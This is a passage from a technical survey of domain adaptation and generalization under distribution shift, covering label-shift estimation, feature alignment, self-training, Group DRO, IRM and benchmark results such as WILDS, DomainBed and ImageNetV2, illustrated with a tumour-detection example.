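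For label shift, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the general form of the calculation that yielded the class weights of 0.2 and 1.8 in the example of crowded and sparse nuclei. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source examples that an existing classifier assigns to class $i$ and that really belong to class $j$. This table is the *confusion matrix*. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class $i$. The classifier confuses the classes at the same rates in both domains, so the vector $w$ of class weights satisfies

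$$\mu = Cw \quad\text{and therefore}\quad w = C^{-1}\mu.$$

Their motivating case is a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients. The true rate $q$ then solves $0.6q + 0.0004(1-q) = 0.05$, which gives 8.3%, well above the 5% it flags.

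The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible and the source contains every class that occurs in the target. The estimate becomes noisy when the classifier barely distinguishes two classes. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two common variants. One adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to 1, and the other fits them by maximum likelihood from the predicted probabilities. All of these methods assume label shift. If a new X-ray machine had raised the false-alarm rate from 0.04% to 5%, the detector would also flag about 5% of patients, and the calculation would wrongly indicate an outbreak.

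### Aligning the features

Weighting can't supply colours that the source hospitals never produced, so alignment methods change the features instead.

CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between the means and covariances of the source and target features, as described in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Training takes a batch from each domain, computes the covariance matrices $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$, and adds a multiple of $\|\Sigma_S-\Sigma_T\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between their entries, to the loss on the source labels.

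Domain-adversarial training (DANN) uses a domain classifier instead. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, took the idea directly from the HΔH line of theory. One encoder feeds both the domain classifier and a label predictor trained on source labels. The domain classifier minimizes its own loss $L_d$, while the encoder minimizes

$$L_y - \gamma L_d,$$

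where $L_y$ is the label loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the alignment. A *gradient reversal layer*, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced, does this within ordinary training. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\gamma$ on the way back, so each step improves the domain classifier and also makes the features harder for it to separate.

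Both methods are usually motivated by covariate shift, but Zhao and colleagues' results showed that they also need source classes to line up with the correct target classes and class frequencies to be similar. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, add that when class frequencies differ, no encoder can match the features both overall and class by class, provided no class's feature distribution is a mixture of the others. To account for differing class frequencies, Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate class weights from a confusion matrix and reweight the source data before aligning the features.

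### Learning from the classifier's own predictions

*Self-training* labels the target data with the classifier's own predictions and trains on those labels as if they were correct. The simplest version, Pseudo-Label, updates the labels with every batch. FixMatch takes the label predicted for a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student updates its labels less often. It trains a teacher fully on the source labels, uses it to label the target data, trains a student on both sets, and repeats.

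Self-training doesn't correspond to any one standard kind of shift. It needs the starting classifier to be right about most target inputs, and its mistakes to be scattered enough for training to correct them. A detector that labels every dark patch as tumour would then be trained on those labels, which would reinforce the mistake.

*Test-time adaptation* starts from a finished classifier and adjusts it on the target inputs, usually without access to the source data. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The simplest method, BN-adapt, replaces the source means and deviations with those of the target. Tent also changes the layers' scale and offset so as to lower the entropy of the predictions,

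$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability assigned to class $k$. With two classes, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 as the classifier goes from 60% to 95% sure, whether or not it is right.

These methods suit shifts in low-level statistics, such as brightness or noise, when class frequencies stay roughly constant. Suppose a feature averages 1 on tumour patches and 0 on normal ones. If half the source patches are tumours, the feature's mean is 0.5, and a patch with a value of 0.3 is classified as normal because it is below the mean. At a hospital where 10% of patches are tumours, the mean is 0.1. After recentring, the same patch is above the mean and is classified as a tumour, even though only the proportion of tumours has changed.

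### Eight datasets with real shifts

Koh and colleagues built WILDS with labelled data only. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets, including 600,030 patches from Camelyon17's test hospital. They tuned every method on labelled data from a separate validation domain (for Camelyon17, the fifth hospital), so test labels did not influence the choice of settings. Every method except ERM trained on the test hospital's unlabelled patches.

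| Method | Accuracy at training hospitals | Accuracy at the new hospital | Standard deviation at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without data augmentation | 85.8% | 70.8% | 7.2 |
| ERM | 90.6% | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| CORAL | 90.4% | 77.9% | 6.6 |
| DANN | 86.9% | 68.4% | 9.2 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3% | 67.7% | 8.2 |
| FixMatch | 91.3% | 71.0% | 4.9 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2% | 86.7% | 1.7 |
| SwAV pretraining | 92.3% | 91.4% | 2.0 |

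Four of the six methods did worse than training without the new hospital's slides. The standard deviations across repeated training runs are large enough that CORAL's deficit could be noise, but the other three dropped by 11 to 14 points, which is harder to attribute to noise.

SwAV, the best-performing method, is as much transfer learning as adaptation. It first trains the encoder on unlabelled patches by clustering them and requiring different views of a patch to fall in the same cluster. It then fine-tunes on the source labels. This nearly closed the performance gap between old and new hospitals.

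Data augmentation alone, meaning training on randomly altered copies of the source patches, added 11 points without using any data from the new hospital. One of the alterations is a random change of colour, which imitates differences in staining. Correctly guessing what would vary between hospitals therefore helped more than Noisy Student's use of 600,030 real patches.

Across all eight datasets the record is poor. Sagawa and colleagues' results contain 35 pairings of an adaptation method with a dataset, and the method's average beat ERM on the shifted data in five of them. One of those wins was by 0.3 points, well within the noise. The other four were Noisy Student and SwAV on the tumour slides and on satellite images of land use. (Two of the datasets involve regression or object detection, which account for seven of the 35 pairings and no wins.)

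Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because the same implementations, apart from CORAL, beat ERM on a standard benchmark that goes from photographs to sketches, and FixMatch did very well there. There was also room to improve on the satellite images. ERM reached 34.8% accuracy in its worst region, and 58.7% when trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" images. Noisy Student, the best method, reached 37.8%, a gain about an eighth as large.

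### Changing the class frequencies

In most adaptation benchmarks, each class is about as common in the target as in the source, as alignment requires. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied the target class frequencies in *RLSbench*. They took 56 source–target pairs from 14 image, text and tabular datasets, including Camelyon17. They kept the source data unchanged and resampled each target to produce class frequencies ranging from the original to severely imbalanced. With repeats, this gave 560 pairs, on which they tested 13 adaptation methods and trained more than 30,000 models. They used accuracy on held-out source data to decide when to stop training.

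When class frequencies stayed the same or nearly so, adaptation often beat training on the source data alone. When they shifted most, every popular method except Noisy Student typically did worse than source-only training. Theory had predicted this for DANN, but it also happened with self-training and test-time adaptation.

Two corrections recovered much of the lost accuracy. During training, Garg and colleagues resampled the data so that all classes were equally common, using the source's labels and the target's predicted labels. After training, they estimated the target's true class frequencies, with methods such as Lipton and colleagues' confusion-matrix calculation, and rescaled the classifier's output probabilities to match. The corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when class frequencies changed greatly, and made less than half a point of difference when the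 frequencies stayed the same. The estimators helped even though they assume pure label shift, which was false in these data.

Even then, no method was best on every type of data. FixMatch with both corrections did best on images, a conditional variant of DANN did best on tabular data, and a plain source-trained classifier with rescaled outputs did best on text. Methods designed for changing class frequencies, including the reweighted alignment of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, often failed to beat source-only training. They improved on the unweighted versions, but by less than the two simple corrections did.

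### Choosing a model without target labels

Garg and colleagues also found that using target labels to decide when to stop training would have gained them about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, which is as large as many of the gains that adaptation papers report. A hospital without labels can't do this, but it is common in research. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, notes that all the methods it compares itself with on one benchmark reported their best target accuracy, which they identified using the target labels.

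Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, studied how to choose a model without target labels. They trained over 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms on eleven shifts in brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, then used 13 label-free scores to choose among them. Some scores use importance weighting to estimate target error from source data, and others reward confident or varied predictions on the target.

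Averaged over the eleven shifts, the best adapted model in the pool reached 84.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), close to the 87.5% of models trained on target labels. The model selected using the best of the 13 scores for each shift reached 78.2%. Even this overstates how well the scores work without target labels, because the best score differed from shift to shift and Xiong and colleagues needed target labels to identify it.

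The 84.5% is also too favourable. For the brain scans, the best model is the one that scored highest out of more than a thousand candidates on roughly 100 scans, and its reported accuracy comes from those same scans, so part of its lead is presumably luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for the widest gap, 10.6 points, which came from a dataset of 5,856 children's chest X-rays.

Comparing an adapted and an unadapted model selected using the same score is more useful for the laboratory. Xiong and colleagues report this comparison for the eight best scores on one of the brain-scan shifts. The adapted model did better with five of the scores, by up to 6.8 points, and worse with the other three, by up to 3.8 points.

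The scores are somewhat informative. Among models from one algorithm, for instance, accuracy on held-out source data had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy, but the correlation was −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the top candidates from all the algorithms. A score that helps decide when to stop training may therefore not help in choosing an algorithm.

Using a few target labels to choose the model worked slightly better. Choosing by accuracy on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the validation images for the other shifts, gave 79.5% on average. Averaging the predictions of many selected models gave 78.0% on average, but only 55.1% on one chest X-ray shift, where choosing a model by the best single score gave 74.9%.

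### Adapting CLIP while it is in use

Much of the recent work starts from a pretrained model such as CLIP and adapts it during use. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 such methods in one codebase on three kinds of data: variants of ImageNet such as sketches and artistic renderings, specialized tasks such as telling aircraft models apart, and photographs with added noise or blur. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods.

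| Method | What it changes | ImageNet variants | Specialized tasks | Noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not adapted | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | The text features of each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | A running estimate of class frequencies | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| Tent | Normalization layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | Normalization layers, using only reliable images | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
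| R-TPT | The text prompt, with a defence against adversarial images | 59.6% | 64.0% | 4.5% |

Adaptation does better here than in WILDS. Of the 23 methods in the main comparison, 21 beat unadapted CLIP on the ImageNet variants, 20 on the specialized tasks and 16 on noise and blur. But most gains are small, and the best method is different for each of the three groups. DeYO gains 9.5 points on noise and blur, which change the low-level statistics of the image, and less than one point on the other two groups.

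Letting adjustments accumulate across images can also sharply reduce accuracy. TPT, an earlier method that tunes the text prompt, normally resets the prompt after each image. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because each update trained the prompt on errors from earlier updates.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, tested 15 methods on 15 datasets and reached a less favourable conclusion. On ten specialized tasks, a small version of CLIP scored 55.8% without adaptation, 57.8% with TPT and 59.4% with ECALP, the best of the newer methods. On SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss, six of the seven methods tested lowered accuracy on these tasks.

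They also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. It rose from 5.7% to 11.3% with TPT and to 32.2% with ECALP, so ECALP was both the most accurate method and the most overconfident. This is roughly what one would expect from methods that reward confidence. It matters at a hospital where a doctor uses the detector's confidence scores to decide which slides to re-examine.

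### How an adapted classifier does elsewhere

SwAV's 91.4% is its accuracy at the hospital whose slides it trained on. Nobody tested the same detector at a sixth hospital. Nearly all the results above have this limitation, because the comparisons test a method on many targets but test each adapted classifier only on the target it adapted to. DomainBed and similar benchmarks for domain generalization withhold all target data during training.

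Accuracy at the training hospitals gives a limited check on how the methods perform outside the target hospital. SwAV and Noisy Student also raised accuracy at the training hospitals, whereas DANN lowered it by 3.7 points, so fitting a classifier to a new hospital can make it less accurate at the old ones.

Improvement on one kind of shift can also coincide with collapse on another. R-TPT raised CLIP's accuracy on adversarially altered images from 1.8% to 37.6% in Sheng and colleagues' tests, and in Huang and colleagues' it brought accuracy on noise and blur down from 25.5% to 4.5%. (The adversarial figure is probably generous, since the attacks were aimed at CLIP without the defence.)

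A manufacturer could respond by selling the adaptation procedure along with the detector, so that each hospital's copy adjusts to the local slides. Robustness would then be a property of the procedure, and showing it would require tests on many targets. *RLSbench* comes closest to such a test, and its results depended heavily on the class frequencies at the target, which the manufacturer doesn't know in advance.

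One WILDS dataset tests whether unlabelled data from some new domains help in others. The task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the 819,120 unlabelled photographs come from 3,215 cameras that appear in neither the labelled training set nor the test set. None of the six methods beat ERM, which scored 32.2 on a measure that weights all species equally. When Sagawa and colleagues also trained ERM on those same photographs with their true labels, it scored 44.0. Training on the photographs can therefore improve performance on unseen cameras a good deal, but none of the methods achieved this without the labels.

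## Controlled experiments: methods that must work on domains not seen in training

The manufacturer has no data from the hospitals that will buy the detector, but it can see how its three training hospitals differ. Researchers have tried two main ways to use such differences. One is to minimize the classifier's error on whichever of several distributions it handles worst, instead of its average error across them. The other is to rely only on features that predict the label in the same way in every training domain.

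### Training for the worst group

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) trains a classifier directly on the worst-case objective, $\min_h \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R_Q(h)$. The trainer has to write down the set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible targets, and a very broad set makes the classifier give up accuracy to guard against distributions that will never occur. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use prior knowledge instead. Someone who suspects a particular spurious correlation divides the training data into groups $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mixture of them. The worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, so the objective becomes

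$$\min_h \max_{g} R_{P_g}(h).$$

*Group DRO* keeps a weight for each group during training, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for test examples.

The main test, Waterbirds, puts photographs of birds on new backgrounds of land or water. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird", so bird type and background define four groups. Most training images show the bird on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land.

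| Training | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, Group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, until training converges | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

With default settings, both networks label every training image correctly. Every group then has almost no training loss, so Group DRO has little left to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which few blond people are men, the two methods tied at 41.1% accuracy on the worst group.

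Regularization stops the network from fitting every training example. Under ERM, it fits the rare group poorly, because that group's 56 images hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the highest group loss, which would be the rare group's if the network fit it poorly.

When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for Group DRO. Sampling all four groups equally often gave 88.0%, so most of the gain came from knowing each training example's group. Equal sampling did not help on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. It scored 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO.

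All of this applies to test data that mixes the training groups in new proportions. Group DRO gives no guarantee for a fourth hospital with its own stain, because that hospital's data is not a mixture of data from the first three.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that a much smaller change works about as well as Group DRO. They trained a network with ERM, froze its encoder, and refit the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Evidently, the ERM encoder had learned what the birds look like, but the last layer had relied too heavily on the background.

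This is transfer learning on a small scale. It keeps the encoder learned from the source and fits a new last layer to a few labelled examples from a different distribution, where the background does not predict the label.

The balancing needs group labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried a version that balanced only the two classes, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.6%, against 32.2% for ERM. (They trained every network from scratch, which is presumably one reason why ERM did so much worse than in the earlier experiments.)

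### Features that predict the same way everywhere

Group DRO requires someone to name the suspicious feature in advance. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, try to discover it from the differences between training domains. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for an encoder $\Phi$ such that a single last layer $w$ is the best possible one in every training domain $e$:

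$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Each constraint is an optimization problem of its own, so in practice they use a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient with respect to $w$ is zero in a domain when scaling all the outputs up or down would not reduce the loss there.

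The test case is Colored MNIST, built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of labels are flipped. Each image is coloured green or red to match its label, but some images get the wrong colour. This happens to 20% of images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
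|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM follows colour, which predicts the label correctly on 85% of the pooled data. Worst-case training over the two domains also chooses colour, because its accuracy in the worse domain is 80%, compared with 75% for the digit. Group DRO would choose the digit if the groups were combinations of colour and label, since the colour rule is always wrong in the groups where colour and label disagree. However, defining those groups requires someone to have thought of colour beforehand.

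IRM rejects colour because a red image has label 1 with probability 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other, and no single last layer can output both. An image of a high digit has label 1 with probability 75% in both. (This argument needs a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. If the loss only counted mistakes, "red means 1" would be the best rule in both domains, and colour would pass.)

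The penalty on colour is small, however. With the usual logarithmic loss, a colour predictor with a constant confidence of 85% has a penalty of only 0.0075 per domain, and its loss is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the digit predictor. The strength $\gamma$ has to exceed about 19 before the digit predictor has the lower total.

### How the invariance penalty can fail

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that features invariant across the training domains are invariant everywhere, but only for linear models and with many varied domains. An encoder that reduces $d$ inputs to $r$ features needs more than $d-r+d/r$ training domains, so one that reduces 100 inputs to 50 features needs more than 52. They have no such theorem for neural networks, although two domains were often enough in their experiments.

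*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the penalized version can fail on a problem with only two binary features. To see how, suppose the labels are $-1$ and $+1$, the loss is squared error, and the digit indicates the wrong label 10% of the time. The colour indicates the wrong label 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. The best predictor that uses only the digit outputs $\pm 0.8$ and has a mean squared error of 0.36 in both domains.

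A predictor can also output $\pm 0.956$ when digit and colour agree and $\pm 0.294$ when they disagree, always with the digit's sign. Its penalty is zero in both training domains, and its errors are 0.30 and 0.33. This predictor uses colour, yet it has a lower IRMv1 objective than the digit predictor at any $\gamma$. If the colour is wrong 90% of the time in a new domain, the colour-using predictor's error rises to 0.76, while the digit predictor's stays at 0.36.

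The original constraint would reject this predictor, because the best output for each combination of digit and colour differs between the domains. The penalty does not detect this because it checks only one overall scale. In this example the predicted class is still always the one the digit indicates, so the problem affects the predictor's confidence but not its accuracy.

According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the failure largely recurs when neural networks are trained on Colored MNIST, though IRMv1 does no worse there than ERM. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ERM on a variant with two colours per label, while training on greyscale images solved the task. IRM's result would be expected if each colour occurred with only one label, because colour would then be a perfectly invariant predictor.

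### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialized methods under equal conditions. Its benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets with three to six domains each, including Colored MNIST, rotated digits, drawings and photographs of the same objects, and pictures from wildlife cameras. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random settings of each method's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and $\gamma$, and trained 45,900 networks in total, including repeats.

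When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0%. CORAL, the best method, averaged 67.2%, while IRM averaged 66.0% and Group DRO, with domains as groups, averaged 65.5%. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. This comparison is less fair, since much of the earlier work on photographs used smaller networks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the older methods might improve just as much with the same techniques.

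### Choosing which model to keep

The ranking depends on how one chooses the settings. The next table separates Colored MNIST from the average of the other six datasets. "Test domain" means choosing the settings by accuracy on labelled data from the held-out domain. DomainBed reports results for this method but does not accept it as valid.

| Method | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on test domain | Other six, chosen on training domains | Other six, chosen on test domain |
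|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.2% | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% |

If IRM succeeds in producing a model that follows the digit, that model scores 75% on held-out data from the two original training domains, while a model that follows the colour scores 85%. Selecting by this score therefore rejects the better model. Test accuracy should then be 10% when the reversed domain is the test domain, and up to 75% in the other two cases, where the reversed domain is in the training set and the correlations between colour and label roughly cancel out. The mean of these three figures is 53%, close to the 52% averages.

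IRM's 18-point improvement requires labels from the target domain, which makes it a weak form of transfer learning. On the other six datasets, IRM trails ERM with either model-selection method.

Holding out a whole training domain and choosing the settings that do best on it matches the manufacturer's problem more closely. In DomainBed this lowered ERM's average accuracy from 67.0% to 63.8%, but about four fifths of the drop came from Colored MNIST. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, suspected that 20 random settings were too few to tune a neural network, so they trained linear classifiers on frozen features, with only one setting to tune, and searched its values finely. Holding out whole domains did better in eight of eleven comparisons, by up to 6.6 points, and worse in the others by at most 0.2. It also led to stronger regularization. A manufacturer with data from three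 hospitals should probably tune its detector on a hospital it did not train on.

Pretraining can also give a model information about the test domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that DomainBed's experiments on photograph datasets start from networks pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On one of these datasets, fitting only a last layer to the pretrained features gave 67.9% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole network on the training domains gave 65.5%. With pretraining that used no labels, the figures were 43.4% and 57.3%. Some of the accuracy that looks like generalization from the training domains therefore comes from the pretrained features.

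### Too few domains

There may be a simpler reason why the specialized methods disappoint, which is that three or four domains are a tiny sample. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on average error over unseen domains, assuming that these come from the same distribution of domains as the training ones. With $n$ training domains, one of its terms is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the bound fails with probability at most $2\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$ and three hospitals this term alone is 2.4, and it takes about 6,600 hospitals to bring it down to 0.05.

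A loose upper bound doesn't show that the problem is hard. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, supply a lower bound. In their construction, each domain labels each of $m$ possible inputs by tossing a biased coin, and the learner has to find out which side each coin favours. However much data a domain provides, it reveals only one toss per input. With $E$ domains (at least as many as the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$), every algorithm can have an expected excess error of at least

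$$c\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $h$ is a lower limit on how biased the coins are and $c$ is a constant. When the coins are nearly fair, halving the error takes four times as many domains. This is a worst case in which domains contradict one another about the labels. Hospitals that agree on what a tumour is could be much easier.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of domains in Colored MNIST, drawing each domain's share of wrong colours at random between 0 and 1. In the test domain, colours were wrong half the time, so a classifier that followed the digit would score 75%.

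| Training domains | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

With many such domains, colour predicts the correct label about half the time on average, so ERM learns to ignore it without a special objective. IRM performed worse throughout, though it ran with default settings.

### Why ordinary training uses the background

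On Colored MNIST, it is reasonable for ERM to use colour, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. ERM's use of the background on Waterbirds is harder to explain, because the bird alone determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found two causes by studying linear classifiers on tasks where the reliable features are enough to predict the label.

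One cause of a classifier's reliance on the background is called *geometric skew*. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards the *max-margin* classifier, the one with the smallest weights that put every example at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. In real image data, separating more examples takes larger weights. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the background to classify the many typical images, so that the weights on the bird only have to be large enough to classify the few exceptions.

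Let $\rho$ be the size of the bird weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all images. If the background feature is $\pm1$, the weight on it satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{\rho}\ \le\ w_{\text{background}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

With $\rho = 0.04$ the weight is at least 0.6. As $\rho$ approaches 1, it falls to 0.

The other cause, *statistical skew*, operates even when the max-margin classifier would ignore the background. At the start of training all examples have similar losses, so the first gradient step follows the average correlation in the data. If the background matches the bird in a fraction $p$ of images, that step moves the background's weight in proportion to $2p-1$, which is 0.9 for $p=0.95$. Later steps reduce the background's influence relative to the bird's, but only as $1/\ln t$ in training time $t$, so increasing $t$ from a thousand to a million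 only halves it.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks by duplicating images in which the spurious feature matched the label until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, but the networks relied more on the spurious feature.

This also helps explain the Waterbirds results. Sampling the groups equally removes the statistical skew but leaves every point where it was, so the geometric skew remains. That fits the finding that Group DRO helps much more when regularization keeps the network from fitting all the training data.

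### Keeping the encoder fixed

These explanations concern how training uses the features. For the tumour slides, the features themselves seem to be the larger problem. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide the error on a new domain into four parts by asking how well different linear classifiers do on the learned features:

- The classifier may already fail on the training domains.
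- The features may not separate the new domain's classes.
- They may separate them, but only with a different classifier from the one that suits the old domains.
- A common classifier may exist that training did not find.

For models that otherwise worked well on Camelyon17, the largest part of the error usually came from features that separated the classes poorly at the unseen hospitals. As training continued, the features of different hospitals became harder to tell apart, and the test hospital's features became less useful. Galstyan and colleagues then froze an encoder pretrained without labels on ImageNet and trained only a linear layer on slides from the three training hospitals. The error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%. Group DRO and IRM on the same frozen features gave errors of 7.8% and 8.1%.

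The frozen network reached 92.3% accuracy without any slides from the new hospital, slightly better than the 91.4% that SwAV reached with 600,030 of them. This isn't enough to conclude that target data are unnecessary, because the frozen network had a different architecture from the one it replaced, and at another unseen hospital its error was 13.8%, compared with 16.4% for ordinary training. But here, too, a transfer learning method improved robustness more than the objectives designed to improve it.

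### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier models $P(Y\mid X)$ and can stop learning once the background is enough to predict the label. A *generative classifier* models $P(X\mid Y)$, what the inputs of each class look like, and picks the class that makes the input most probable after adjusting for class frequencies. To do this well on photos of birds by a lake, it has to model both the bird and the lake.

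Li and colleagues classify images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to the test image, use the network to remove it once for each class, conditioned on that class, and choose the class with the smallest error. For text, they put a class marker at the start and choose the marker that makes the text most probable under a language model. They trained all models from scratch and tuned them without group labels or test domains.

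| Dataset | Same distribution, ERM | Same distribution, generative | After the shift, ERM | After the shift, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

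The shifted figure is accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other four datasets. Generative classifiers did best on all five, including when compared with three methods designed to counter spurious correlations without group labels. On Waterbirds and FMoW, their advantage was about what their higher accuracy before the shift would predict. On CelebA and CivilComments, they gained robustness but lost ordinary accuracy, nearly 11 points on CivilComments.

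Further experiments support the explanation that modelling the whole input preserves the learning signal. The gradient from typical examples soon vanished in the ordinary comment classifier but not in the generative one. Training an ordinary classifier to model the text as well, without conditioning on the class, left its worst-group accuracy unchanged at about 35%. Larger ordinary networks did not help on Waterbirds either.

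The advantage of generative classifiers depends on the data. In a simulation with one reliable feature, one spurious feature and many noisy ones, a linear generative classifier ignored the spurious feature after training on as few as 16 examples. But when Li and colleagues made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both before and after the shift. The diffusion version also has to run the network many times for every class, which they describe as too much computation to be practical at present.

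## Comparisons across many models: do accuracy, transfer and robustness rise together?

Specialized training methods rarely beat ordinary training on new domains, but ordinarily trained classifiers differ greatly from one another. The manufacturer could pick the detector that is most accurate on fresh slides from its training hospitals and hope it is also the most accurate elsewhere. That works only if *in-distribution accuracy*, measured on new data from the source domain, rises with *out-of-distribution accuracy*, measured on a different domain. Researchers test this by running hundreds or thousands of trained models on data from both domains.

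### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so they might have been fitting those images rather than the task. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by collecting a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew 10,000 images from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals, and paid crowdworkers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes.

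Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. However, the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line described the relation well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

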